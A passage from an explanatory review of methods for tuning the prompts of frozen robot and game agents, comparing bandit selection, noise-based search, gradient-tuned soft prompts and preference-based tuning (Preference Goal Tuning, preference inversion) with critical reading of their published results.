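With 100 segments and three slots, step 1 takes 300 predictions. The number of predictions grows linearly with the number of slots, so a fourth slot adds only 100, although it multiplies the number of complete prompts by 100. Each run also provides information about three segments, and because a reward model gives similar predictions for similar segments, the program doesn't have to try all 300 options.

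A run produces only one return for the whole prompt, so if a good segment shares the prompt with two bad ones, all three reward models receive the same mediocre score. The good segment stands out only after it has appeared in several different combinations.

The researchers tried three standard rules for exploring. The simplest, ε-greedy, usually takes the segment with the highest prediction but picks one at random 10% of the time. Upper confidence bounds (UCB) adds a bonus to segments whose value is still uncertain. Thompson sampling draws a reward model at random from those that fit the results so far and follows its predictions.

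A reward model can take a segment's raw numbers as input, but there may be many of them. The simulated ant has 27 numbers in its state and eight in its action, so a 20-step segment contains $20\times(27+8+1)=720$ numbers. The reward model can instead use the frozen agent's internal representation of the segment, whose size doesn't depend on the segment's length. With two 20-step segments and Thompson sampling, this cut the tuning time for an ant task from about 172 minutes to 34. Returns were broadly similar with either input.

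### Do segments contribute separately?

Using a separate model for each slot makes sense only if a segment's value doesn't depend much on the other segments. The researchers write this assumption as

$$\text{return}=\frac{\phi_1(s_1)+\phi_2(s_2)+\dots+\phi_J(s_J)}{J}+h,\qquad |h|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the number of slots, $s_j$ is the segment in slot $j$, $\phi_j(s_j)$ is its value there, and $h$ covers everything that depends on the combination. They then bound the regret, which is the total return lost over $K$ runs by not using the best prompt from the start:

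$$\text{Regret}(K)\le\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\text{Regret}_j(K)+2K\varepsilon.$$

For standard bandit algorithms, the first term grows more slowly than the number of runs, so its contribution to the average loss per run shrinks. The second term's contribution doesn't shrink, because in every run the best prompt may be up to $\varepsilon$ better than predicted from the separate values, and the chosen prompt up to $\varepsilon$ worse.

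To support the assumption, the researchers built prompts for their toy task with one segment that identifies the task and others that contain little information about it. The average return was 6.3, and the order of the segments hardly affected it. When they hid the uninformative segments from the network, the return was 5.9. When they hid the informative one, it fell to −34.1.

This shows that one good segment is enough, but not that each segment adds a separate amount to the return. Suppose that a prompt with two slots returns about 6 whenever it contains at least one informative segment, and −34 when it contains none. Any sum of separate segment values is then off by at least 10 points for at least one of the four combinations, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 10. The bound therefore permits an average loss of 20 points per run, which is too loose to be useful in a task where the highest possible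 return is 10.

The method can still work, because putting an informative segment into a slot helps in some combinations and hurts in none, and a reward model can learn this from averages. It would have more trouble if the segments complemented each other, for example if one showed which direction to run and another showed how fast. Each test prompt had only one informative segment, so the tests couldn't show how the method handles such cases. In a separate synthetic benchmark, the interaction term stayed small and the slot-by-slot method beat ordinary bandits on large problems, but the researchers designed that benchmark's reward function themselves.

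### Selection against perturbation

In the toy task, a point must move across a plane to a hidden goal and stop there. It earns a reward of up to 10 for stopping close to the goal. Otherwise, it receives a penalty that grows with its distance from the goal. The point always starts in the same place, so a segment from early in a demonstration gives little information about where the goal is.

The researchers compared their bandit with two methods that add noise to a randomly chosen segment: ZO-RankSGD, the ranking algorithm behind Prompt-Tuning DT, and hill climbing, which tries one noisy copy at a time and keeps it if its return beats the best so far. With a single three-step segment, the untuned agent averaged 0.0, ZO-RankSGD −0.6, hill climbing 5.8 and the bandit with Thompson sampling 9.9. With four segments, a random prompt usually included something useful, and the untuned agent reached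 8.3. The bandit reached 9.8, but hill climbing and ZO-RankSGD scored only 6.2 and 3.1, worse than no tuning. Rietz and colleagues suggest that adding noise across the whole prompt damages segments that were already good.

The tests on simulated robots used the same 250 runs per task. The table gives the returns on tasks absent from training, with a prompt of one five-step segment:

| Method | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir | Pick-place (robot arm) |
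|---|---|---|---|
| Random segment, no tuning | −64.8 ± 36.9 | 363.9 ± 105.4 | 502.8 ± 64.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | −129.1 ± 65.9 | 306.3 ± 63.9 | 495.4 ± 57.9 |
| Hill climbing | −53.8 ± 23.6 | 355.8 ± 135.2 | 560.9 ± 27.0 |
| ZO-RankSGD | −59.9 ± 32.4 | 383.6 ± 193.4 | 503.6 ± 66.2 |
| Bandit, ε-greedy | −30.0 ± 21.1 | 480.9 ± 84.8 | 530.3 ± 51.6 |
| Bandit, Thompson sampling | −29.3 ± 21.3 | 466.1 ± 79.5 | 551.3 ± 34.5 |
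| Bandit, UCB | −43.0 ± 15.7 | 376.7 ± 82.3 | 512.3 ± 69.6 |

On Cheetah-vel, the two best bandits cut the penalty by more than half. ZO-RankSGD gains about five points, close to the four that Hu and colleagues reported for Prompt-Tuning DT. All the bandits except UCB also do well on Ant-dir, but hill climbing scores highest on the robot arm. The spreads are wide, probably in part because some target speeds and directions are harder than others.

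*Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits* calls the improvement consistent, which is too strong. On the cheetah tasks used in training, the ε-greedy bandit with raw segments scored −76.5, far below the untuned agent's −44.8, while Thompson sampling reached −33.6. Someone with a new task wouldn't know in advance which exploration rule to use. The bandits' advantage on unseen cheetah tasks also shrinks with a longer prompt. With two 20-step segments, the untuned agent scored −41.0, ZO-RankSGD −36.6, and the three bandits between −25.2 and −35.8.

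The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to perturbation. ZO-RankSGD used five candidates per ranking, so 250 runs allowed only 50 updates, whereas Hu and colleagues' settings allow up to 3,000 candidate runs. But more runs may not have closed the gap. In the first version of the toy experiment, Rietz and colleagues gave ZO-RankSGD 1,250 runs and the bandit 250, and the bandit still improved faster.

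A bigger concern is the size of the noise, which fell from 1.1 to 0.1 over the search. In the toy task, the point moves at most 0.1 per step, so unless the program rescaled the coordinates first, early candidates contained jumps about ten times that long. Tang and colleagues recommend keeping the noise small. With less noise, perturbation might have done little damage to good prompts.

The bandit also started with more information, since it could draw on the whole set of demonstrations while the perturbation methods started from one random segment. A natural next experiment would use a bandit to find a good segment and then a few rounds of ranking to refine it.

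Selection is especially useful when nobody knows which demonstrations are good. The researchers mixed expert and novice demonstrations for one of the toy tasks and compared random prompts with selected ones:

| Share of expert demonstrations | Random prompts | Bandit, ε-greedy | Bandit, UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −39.4 | −12.1 | −3.8 |
| 10% | −40.8 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 20% | −49.6 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 0.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

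When one demonstration in five came from an expert, UCB nearly reached the maximum. With no expert demonstrations, it improved the score greatly, but the score still ended below zero. A bandit can only choose among recorded segments, so if none identifies the task well, someone has to record a new one or alter an old one.

### Learning the prompt by gradient descent

A soft prompt does not have to follow the format of states and actions. The program feeds vectors directly into the network and adjusts them by gradient descent, so it needs access to the network's internals and a loss to minimise. But it can change thousands of numbers at once without running the robot for each change.

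Zheng, Shen and colleagues, in *Decomposed Prompt Decision Transformer for Efficient Unseen Task Generalization*, a paper from 2024, used this approach to separate what many tasks have in common from what is particular to each. A single soft prompt for all the training tasks works poorly, because one task's gradient may push a number up while another's pushes it down. They therefore build the prompt for task $k$ from two parts:

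$$P_k^*=P_c\circ(v_k\otimes u_k).$$

All tasks share $P_c$, a table with one row per token, and each task has its own $v_k$ and $u_k$. In the simplest version, $v_k$ holds one multiplier for each row, $u_k$ holds one multiplier for each column, and $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. If a shared entry is 0.5, its row multiplier is 1.2 and its column multiplier is 0.9, the corresponding entry in the task's prompt is $0.5\times1.2\times0.9=0.54$. With 30 tokens of 768 numbers each, the shared table has 23,040 entries, and each task adds only $30+768=798$ numbers.

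The formula alone doesn't ensure that shared knowledge ends up in the shared part, so Zheng and colleagues first train a separate "teacher" prompt for each task in the ordinary way. They then train the two parts to predict the recorded actions and, at the same time, to reproduce the teacher prompts when multiplied together. The network's weights come from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and stay frozen.

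For a new task, the program keeps only the shared part and adapts it. If there is a demonstration, it continues gradient descent on that one trajectory. If there is none, it has the robot take random actions and adjusts the prompt until the average and spread of the activity in each layer match those from training. This makes the network process the new inputs more like its training inputs, but provides little information about what the new task requires.

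On Cheetah-vel, the agent scored −30.7 with one demonstration and −139.9 without one, hardly better than the −146.6 that Hu and colleagues measured for an agent with no prompt. On Cheetah-dir, a demonstration raised the score from 50 to 955. Zheng and colleagues report the best average in both settings, but nearly all of the success on these running tasks depends on having a demonstration.

With one demonstration, their method beat Prompt-DT on four of five benchmarks, losing only on Ant-dir. On Cheetah-vel, it scored −30.7 against Prompt-DT's −37.8. Part of the advantage came from starting the network with GPT-2's weights, without which the Cheetah-vel score fell to −48.1. The experiment did not include Prompt-Tuning DT, so it leaves open whether gradients produce better prompts than rankings do.

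Gradient descent can also do much more damage. When Zheng and colleagues tuned the shared prompt on 200 steps of random behaviour, the return on Cheetah-vel fell to −935.7, several times worse than with no prompt. Hu and colleagues' ranking search got about the same return whatever data it used. Data quality matters more for a search that can move a prompt a long way, because it can also move it in a bad direction.

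### Changing how the agent reads a prompt

Some researchers have kept real demonstrations as prompts and improved the agent that uses them. Yang and Xu (2024), in *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Fewshot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer*, started from a small language model, replaced its word layers with layers for states and actions, and trained it on robot data with low-rank updates. They also added a training objective for distinguishing tasks by their prompts. The agent, LPDT, uses an unaltered demonstration segment as its prompt for a new task.

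The better of LPDT's two versions beat Prompt-DT on Cheetah-vel, scoring −31.6 against −34.7, but both versions did worse than Prompt-DT on two robot-arm tasks. Yang and Xu suggest that language and robot control may be too different for the language model's knowledge to carry over.

Yang and Xu's comparison with Prompt-Tuning DT is unreliable, because they found no published code and copied the scores from Hu and colleagues' paper. On the robot-arm reaching task, an untuned Prompt-DT scores 692 in Yang and Xu's experiments and 470 in Hu and colleagues'. That 222-point gap between two versions of the same baseline is far larger than any gain from prompt tuning on the task. Only comparisons within one experiment provide much evidence about which method is better, and of the work discussed here, only the bandit experiments test selection and perturbation side by side.

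Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer (2024), by Wang, Wang and Qi, gives the agent two kinds of context. One encodes information about the task, and the other consists of demonstration segments that guide the agent as it acts. According to *Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits*, the hierarchical method needs many demonstrations, whereas a bandit can work with a few.

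A more recent agent takes both a demonstration and a written description of the task as prompts. In *LLM-Driven Policy Diffusion*, Zhang and Guo (2025) measured its success rate on three robot-arm tasks it had not been trained on. It averaged 76% with both prompts, 73% with only the text, 69% with only the demonstration and 66% with neither. On each task, the difference between text alone and demonstration alone is within the spread. But a sentence such as "push the puck to a goal" is easier to check than a recording, and it apparently helped at least as much.

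### What a person can check

A selected segment is a recording of something that happened, so someone can replay it and look up which demonstration it came from. A five-step segment is too short to judge by eye, so in practice they would watch the whole demonstration. If they saw the cheetah running in the wrong direction or dragging a leg, they could remove that demonstration before the search begins.

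An altered segment may describe something impossible. If a cheetah's thigh is at an angle of 0.10 radians and turning at 2 radians per second, it should be at about 0.20 radians one step later. Noise can change the second angle to 0.05, so the leg moves backwards while its recorded velocity points forwards. The returns-to-go can also become inconsistent. In Cheetah-vel, values of −10.0 and then −9.8 mean that the first step earned −0.2. If noise changes them to −10.1 and −10.2, the step appears to have earned +0.1, but rewards in this task are never positive. The toy task's "stop" action is either on or off, but noise can give it a meaningless value such as 0.4.

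A simulator might still draw each altered state, but the resulting clip would not show anything a robot actually did. *Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits* shows ZO-RankSGD moving prompts towards the goal in the toy task and sometimes past it, to positions outside the data. Soft tokens are even harder to inspect because they have no joint angles or positions to draw.

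Selection lets people approve every segment the search may use. With 100 segments, this would take an afternoon at most. People can't approve every prompt a perturbation search might use, because it can produce endless new ones, but they could limit how far it may change each number in the prompt.

Approving the segments doesn't amount to approving the agent's behaviour. A clip of a cheetah running smoothly shows what the demonstrator did, but not what the frozen agent will do after a stumble or which part of the clip the network responds to. In the toy task, the network gave most attention to the informative segment in 99% of the runs, but the researchers also found cases where it spread its attention almost evenly over segments that should have been uninformative. Filling three slots from 100 approved segments also allows a million different prompts, far too many to test one by one.

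An impossible-looking prompt doesn't show that the agent will behave badly, because the prompt is only an input and the robot that follows it still moves according to the simulator's physics. Whichever method produced the prompt, finding out what the agent does requires running it in many situations, including ones the demonstrations don't cover. A readable prompt makes it easier to catch a wrong instruction before those tests and to work out what went wrong after them.

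## Can comparisons made by people steer a frozen agent?

The robot experiments described so far ranked prompts by a simulator's reward or an imitation loss. Two other methods come closer to using human judgement. Preference Goal Tuning adapts agents that play Minecraft, and preference inversion adapts a planner for simulated walking robots. Both keep the agent frozen and learn a short vector from examples of preferred and rejected behaviour. For each method, most tests used scripted labels and one small test used labels from people.

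### Tuning the goal of a Minecraft agent

Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players gather materials, make tools and build things. Several research agents for the game convert an instruction into a vector, called the goal embedding, which the policy network takes as input along with its observations. GROOT takes its instructions as gameplay videos, and STEVE-1 takes them as text. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) kept both agents' networks frozen and tuned the goal embedding. For GROOT, this means adjusting 512 numbers instead of the about 86 million adjusted in full fine-tuning.

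A tuned goal vector need not match any video or sentence, so it is a soft prompt. One round of tuning works like this:

1. The program encodes an ordinary instruction as a starting vector, $g_{\text{ref}}$.
2. The frozen agent attempts the task many times with this vector. The results vary from one attempt to the next.
3. A person or a reward function picks out good and bad attempts. The published settings list 180 of each.
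4. The program pairs good attempts with bad ones at random and adjusts a copy of the vector, $g$, so that the good attempts become more likely relative to the bad ones. It reshuffles the pairs on every pass through the data.
5. The tuned vector becomes the starting vector for the next round.

Scores kept rising for up to three rounds. In step 3, a person only sorts attempts into good and bad, and the program pairs the good ones with the bad ones. With 180 of each, there are 32,400 possible pairs, but they contain no more information than the 360 labels.

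### From a preference to a loss

The loss in step 4 comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method for training language models. Christiano and colleagues had earlier fitted a reward function to the preference labels and then trained an agent on that reward. DPO combines these two stages, so it needs no separate reward function.

Suppose that each trajectory $\tau$ has a hidden reward $R(\tau)$, and that the agent produces it with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ before tuning. We want the agent to earn more reward without straying too far from its original behaviour. The usual way to balance these aims is to make each trajectory more or less likely according to its reward:

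$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the agent closer to its original behaviour. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a preference from the difference between two rewards. The term with $Z$ is the same for both trajectories, so it cancels. If $\tau^w$ is the preferred trajectory and $\tau^l$ the rejected one, then

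$$P(\tau^w\succ\tau^l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p^*(\tau^w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^w)}-\beta\log\frac{p^*(\tau^l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

This formula contains only probabilities of behaviour. The program can therefore replace $p^*$ with $p_g$, the behaviour of the frozen agent with vector $g$, and look for the $g$ that makes the observed labels most probable.

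The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the game responds to each action, which the program cannot calculate. But the game responds to an action in the same way whichever vector produced it, so these factors cancel as well. Only the agent's action probabilities $\pi$ remain:

$$\ell_g(\tau)=\log\frac{p_g(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g_{\text{ref}})}.$$

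The loss is the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_g(\tau^w)-\ell_g(\tau^l)]\big).$$

At the start, $g$ equals $g_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx0.69$. Suppose tuning raises the good trajectory's log-ratio to 2 and lowers the bad one's to −1. With $\beta=0.6$, the value Zhao and colleagues used in Minecraft, the predicted probability of the correct preference rises to $\sigma(1.8)\approx0.86$ and the loss falls to 0.15.

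The loss would be equally low if the two log-ratios were −1 and −4. The good trajectory would then be only about 0.37 times as likely as before, and the lost probability would have gone to other trajectories, which may have no labels. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour, and the researchers still have to run the tuned agent to find out how it performs.

The derivation also assumes that some vector makes the frozen agent behave exactly like $p^*$. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally false, since a vector of 512 numbers cannot produce every possible change in behaviour. Tuning then finds the vector that best fits the labels, but even that vector may fit them badly.

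### Gains on 17 tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 17 Minecraft tasks and report average relative gains of 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. They also tested the tuned vectors with a different world, landscape, tool or object position.

| Agent and surroundings | Mean relative gain | Median relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| GROOT, as in tuning | 72.0% | 34% |
| GROOT, changed | 73.8% | 21% |
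| STEVE-1, as in tuning | 81.6% | 30% |
| STEVE-1, changed | 36.9% | 33% |

The medians, calculated from the results for each task, give a better idea of a typical gain than the means, because relative gains become very large when an agent starts near zero. On one task GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a relative gain of 517%, and without that task its mean gain would be 44%. The improvement on this task is probably still real, since the agent succeeded in about 12 of 1,000 runs before tuning and 37 of 500 afterwards, but the tuned agent fails in more than 90% of runs.

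STEVE-1's mean covers only 15 tasks because the agent never succeeded at the other two, before or after tuning. Its success rate at hunting fell from 2.9% to 1.0% after tuning.

The tuned agents' performance depended little on the starting instruction in collecting wood, the one task where Zhao and colleagues tested this. They started from five different instructions, and each tuned vector outperformed the best instruction a person had chosen. With Prompt-Tuning DT, however, a poor starting prompt led to a poor final prompt, perhaps because that method searches by ranking rather than by gradients.

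The bad attempts were essential. When Zhao and colleagues tuned the vector to imitate only the good attempts, scores fell on three of four tasks. The success rate for mining obsidian, a hard rock that is slow to break, dropped from 42.0% to 18.2%, whereas tuning with the DPO loss raised it to 57.2%. The researchers think this is because imitation does nothing to discourage common but ineffective behaviour. Good and bad attempts at the same task probably share most of their actions, such as walking and looking around. Imitation makes all of these more likely, while tuning with the DPO loss focuses on what distinguishes the good attempts from the bad.

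The results also depend on the choice of loss. Zhao and colleagues tried two alternative losses on six tasks with GROOT. One, SLiC-HF, improved the score on five tasks but lowered the success rate for obsidian to 34.4%.

### How it compares with changing the weights

The abstract of *Preference Goal Tuning* claims a 13.4% advantage over full fine-tuning in changed surroundings, based on six tasks with GROOT. In the original surroundings, full fine-tuning did better than the tuned vector on three tasks, worse on two and equally well on one. In changed surroundings, the tuned vector did better on all six.

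The individual differences are small. The largest relative difference is for obsidian, with success rates of 8.2% and 6.0%. If both agents had 500 runs, that is 41 successes against 30, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Six wins out of six are harder to attribute to chance, but each task had only three unseen scenarios, so the results don't cover a wide range of surroundings.

Low-rank updates are a closer match for the tuned vector. With the same labels, they beat it in changed surroundings on two of the six tasks, including obsidian at 10.6%. They change 393,000 numbers, far more than the vector's 512 but a tiny fraction of the network. Zhao and colleagues argue plausibly that full fine-tuning memorises details of the training worlds, but the results do not show that an agent must be frozen to avoid this.

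Another advantage of using a separate vector for each task is that tuning one cannot affect the behaviour that another produces, so one person's preferences could not overwrite someone else's. Zhao and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning a single agent on four tasks in a row, which can make an agent forget earlier tasks. The agent forgot very little, so the advantage of separate vectors was small in this experiment. After all four tasks, an agent without any protection against forgetting still mined obsidian in 61.2% of runs, compared with 62.2% for an agent fine-tuned on that task alone.

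### The one task that people judged

The game's reward function provided the labels for all 17 tasks in the main results. Zhao and colleagues had removed tasks whose reward they could not read directly from the game, including building tasks, whose results they regard as subjective. This excluded some of the tasks for which human judgement would be most useful. They also used the method to tune a robot-arm agent, with labels based on whether each attempt succeeded.

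The plain-language summary of *Preference Goal Tuning* for the ICML conference in 2026 mentions comparing attempts "using human judgments or task rewards". Human judgements appear in a single extra experiment, in which GROOT had to climb a nearby hill. People ranked the agent's attempts, which gave 40 good and 40 bad examples for tuning. The researchers then used human rankings again to compare the untuned, fully fine-tuned and vector-tuned agents. They turned these rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating players from the results of their games:

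| Agent | Surroundings as in tuning | Changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 24.8 ± 0.9 | 25.1 ± 1.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 25.4 ± 0.9 | 25.0 ± 1.2 |
| Tuned goal vector | 26.0 ± 0.9 | 26.0 ± 1.2 |

The tuned vector scores highest in both columns, but its lead over the untuned agent is smaller than the uncertainty in that lead. Even if the lead were exactly 1.2 points, it would be modest, because under TrueSkill's usual settings people would prefer the tuned agent's attempt about 58% of the time. Zhao and colleagues themselves say confidence in the ranking is "not high".

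The paper does not report how many people did the ranking. Climbing is also an odd choice for a test of subjective preference, since height gained would be a reasonable measure of success. So this experiment is little evidence that the method can capture a preference that would be hard to write as a reward.

### A preference vector for a planner

Preference inversion offers better evidence on that point. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a diffusion planner, which generates a whole trajectory of states and actions at once. The planner starts with random numbers. A network then estimates how much of each number is noise, removes some of it, and repeats this until a plausible trajectory remains.

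Ng and colleagues gave the network an extra input, which they call a preference latent embedding. In their main experiments it is a vector $z$ of 16 numbers between 0 and 1. The planner learns to use it during pretraining, from recordings without rewards or preference labels.

For each training example, the program hides a short segment of a recorded episode. It passes the rest of the episode through a small network layer, averages the output over time and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1 to get a vector $z$. The planner then learns to remove noise from the hidden segment using $z$. If a robot runs with long strides in the rest of the episode, it probably does in the hidden segment too, so a $z$ that captures the style of movement helps the planner reconstruct the segment.

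After this training, similar trajectories have similar vectors. When Ng and colleagues plotted the vectors for datasets of mixed quality, trajectories with high returns tended to lie in different regions from those with low returns, although the planner had never received a reward. This makes adaptation easier because the program only has to find the right region.

To adapt the planner to a user, the program freezes all its weights and starts with two random vectors. It tunes the winner vector $z_w$ to help the planner reconstruct the trajectories that the user preferred, and the loser vector $z_l$ to help it reconstruct those that the user rejected. With $\epsilon$ as the noise that the program added to a trajectory, $\epsilon_\theta$ as the planner's estimate of it and $k$ as the noise level, the loss is the average of

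$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^w_k,z_w,k)\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^l_k,z_l,k)\rVert^2.$$

The term for winners contains only $z_w$ and the term for losers contains only $z_l$, so the program can tune both vectors at once without interference. The loss therefore also ignores which loser a winner beat, so a mediocre trajectory that beat a terrible one counts as much as an excellent one that beat a good one. If a user could rank all the trajectories from worst to best, the winner of a random pair would on average be only two-thirds of the way up.

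### Combining winners and losers

When the planner generates a new trajectory, it uses both vectors. At each step it estimates the noise once with the winner vector and once with the loser vector, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\dot\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_w)+u\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_w)-\epsilon_\theta(z_l)].$$

It then makes a third estimate with no preference vector, written $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference from that one too:

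$$\hat\epsilon=\dot\epsilon+v\,[\dot\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)].$$

The numbers $u$ and $v$ set the strength of each push. Suppose the noise estimate for one joint angle is 0.50 with the winner vector, 0.30 with the loser vector and 0.40 with neither. With $u=0.02$, as in the main experiments, the first formula gives $0.50+0.02\times0.20=0.504$. If $v$ were 1, the second would give $0.504+0.104=0.608$. The planner removes the estimated noise, so the trajectory moves towards what is typical of winners and slightly away from what is typical of losers.

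Ng and colleagues found that the loser vector improved scores by only about 1% to 3% at the best setting, and that it helped more when there were few labels. Using the winner vector alone, which amounts to imitating preferred behaviour, produced most of the gain.

This seems to conflict with the Minecraft results, where imitation usually made the agent worse. One likely reason is that the examples came from different sources. Ng and colleagues took theirs from recordings of policies of very different quality, so a typical winner could differ a lot from a typical loser. In the Minecraft experiments, the same agent produced all the attempts with the same goal vector, so there was much less to learn from imitating the winners.

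### Main tests with scripted labels

Ng and colleagues' main experiments used recordings of three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, from the D4RL collection. Each robot had two datasets, one that mixed mediocre and expert recordings and one recorded while an agent was still in training.

A script labelled the pairs of trajectory segments by their returns, although the paper refers to "human-annotated queries" when it presents these results. The researchers tested 10, 25, 50 and 100 pairs, and compared preference inversion with alternatives including a learned reward model that guides the planner, full fine-tuning with DPO, and low-rank updates.

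Preference inversion did better than the alternatives across the six datasets, with the largest advantage when labels were scarce. With fewer than 50 labeled pairs, the other methods often made the planner worse than before adaptation, while preference inversion improved it with only 10. Fifty pairs were generally enough for most of the benefit, although one Hopper dataset needed 100.

Preference inversion was also less sensitive to the length of training. All methods did best after about 5,000 updates. After that, fine-tuned planners declined steadily, then rapidly after 30,000 updates, while preference inversion dropped slightly and stayed stable. This stability is useful when adapting an agent to a real person, because there may be no score for deciding when to stop training.

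In these results, the method needed few labels to recover a return, but the vectors for these datasets already separated high returns from low ones. The results therefore don't show that it can learn what a person wants with equally few labels. A preference that has little to do with the main differences in the recordings might take more.

### Three people and a walking robot

Ng and colleagues recognised that this kind of test favours high reward over variety, so they designed an experiment in which reward would be little help in choosing between behaviours. They first trained policies for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, that all earned high rewards but moved in different ways. They then pretrained the planner on 750 episodes recorded from these policies.

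Three users then compared 100 pairs of trajectories each. The researchers asked them to choose consistently and to write down their criteria. User A wanted the back leg to swing up high and the body to lean forward. User B preferred an upright body, a bent front knee and the back leg at 45 degrees. User C wanted gentle hopping with fairly fast strides. The standard reward specifies none of these gaits, and it would be much harder to write a reward function for "gentle hopping" than to recognise it.

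The researchers adapted the planner separately for each user and generated 100 trajectories with each method. The users then looked at samples from preference inversion and the two strongest alternatives, and chose those that best matched their own criteria. Ng and colleagues chart the result and report that preference inversion received "the vast majority of votes". They also show trajectories from the adapted planner that resemble the three descriptions.

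This is more direct evidence than the Minecraft experiment provides, because the people whose preferences shaped the behaviour also judged the result. It suggests that comparisons can steer a frozen planner towards something its usual reward does not measure.

Three users are too few to tell how often this would work. Even if all three favoured preference inversion, that would happen about one time in twenty if only 37% of people favoured it. More votes from the same three users would give better evidence of their own preferences, but little about other people's. Ng and colleagues call the study an initial indication and plan to survey more users.

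The task was also easier than many real ones. Each user had a clear visual criterion and tried to apply it consistently, whereas people often care about several things at once or change their minds. The pairs came from the same set of policies as the pretraining data, so the planner had probably seen movements close to what each user wanted.

The vote was relative, so a user could choose the closest of three samples even if none was close. The researchers also do not say whether the users knew which method had produced each sample, which could have influenced their choices. Ratings of how well each sample met the criterion, given by users who did not know the method, would have addressed both problems.

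### What each method asks of people

| | Preference Goal Tuning | Preference inversion |
|---|---|---|
| What the program tunes | One goal vector of 512 numbers | A winner vector and a loser vector, 16 numbers each in the main tests |
| Feedback in the main tests | 180 good and 180 bad attempts, selected by the game's reward | 10 to 100 pairs, labelled by return |
| Feedback from people | 40 good and 40 bad attempts at one task | 100 pairs from each of three users |
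| What people judged | How well the agent climbed a hill | Which movement better fitted the user's own criterion |
| Who evaluated the result | People who ranked the agents' attempts | The three users who gave the labels |
| Result of the human test | A lead smaller than its uncertainty | Most votes among three methods |

Either method would take far less of a person's time than Prompt-Tuning DT, which might take hours. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, so labelling 100 pairs would take between five and eight minutes. Minecraft normally runs at 20 steps per second, so an attempt that reaches the tests' limit of 200 steps lasts ten seconds. Watching 360 such attempts would take an hour, and watching the 80 from the climbing experiment would take less than 15 minutes. These are minimum times, since people may need to watch additional attempts to find the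 best and worst.

Preference inversion can learn from existing recordings without the agent having to act, which is safer if a clumsy robot could hurt someone. Preference Goal Tuning needs the agent to make new attempts in every round, but people then judge what the agent itself does, so they can more easily notice and reject a bad habit that doesn't appear in any recording.

People's preferences can also guide changes to the agent's weights. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) learned a reward function from preferences and then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a pretrained robot policy on that reward. This allows larger changes than a short vector can make, but it requires training the policy further for each new preference.

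Preference Goal Tuning and preference inversion avoid that training but, unlike a search by ranking, they still need gradients from inside the network.

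## What can a prompt change in a frozen agent, and what can it not?

A search over prompts can only find behaviour that some prompt produces in the frozen agent. The agent's weights determine the range of such behaviour, so better feedback or a better search method cannot expand it.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose an explanation of what prompts can and cannot change. They argue that a network pretrained on many tasks behaves as if it had a prior, or starting odds on which task it faces, and that a prompt is evidence that shifts these odds. They tested this explanation on coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible prediction exactly.

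### A prompt as evidence

Their pretraining repeats one simple routine. The program picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and flips it 100 times. It then adjusts the network's weights to improve its prediction of each flip from the earlier ones. The coin changes every time, so there is no single bias to memorise. The network makes the smallest errors if it infers the coin's bias from the flips so far, as Bayes' rule prescribes:

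$$p(\text{task}\mid\text{flips})\;\propto\;P(\text{flips}\mid\text{task})\;p(\text{task}).$$

The last factor is the prior, which reflects how often each task came up in pretraining. The ideal prediction averages the predictions for all tasks, weighting each by the task's updated probability. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small networks trained this way came very close to the ideal. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts only through its input, so a prompt works like an invented beginning to the sequence.

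Prompt-DT's training has the same form, with target speeds in place of coins.

For a coin with a uniform prior, the ideal estimate after $k$ heads in $n$ flips is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose we want the network to predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. One head in eight flips gives exactly the right estimate, $2/10=0.2$, and so do 19 heads in 98 flips, $20/100=0.2$. The difference shows when the next flip comes up heads:

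| Prompt | Estimate | Estimate after one more head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 head in 8 flips | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 19 heads in 98 flips | 0.20 | 0.208 |

If the coin has a bias of 0.2, the prediction should stay at 0.2 regardless of later flips. A good prompt therefore has to move the estimate to the right value and supply enough evidence to keep it there.

Genewein and colleagues show that such a prompt always exists, if it can be long enough, when there is one target task and pretraining covered it. Pretraining can cover a task without including that exact case. For example, if the biases of the training coins were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.2 is covered even if no coin had exactly that bias.

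### Two coins at once

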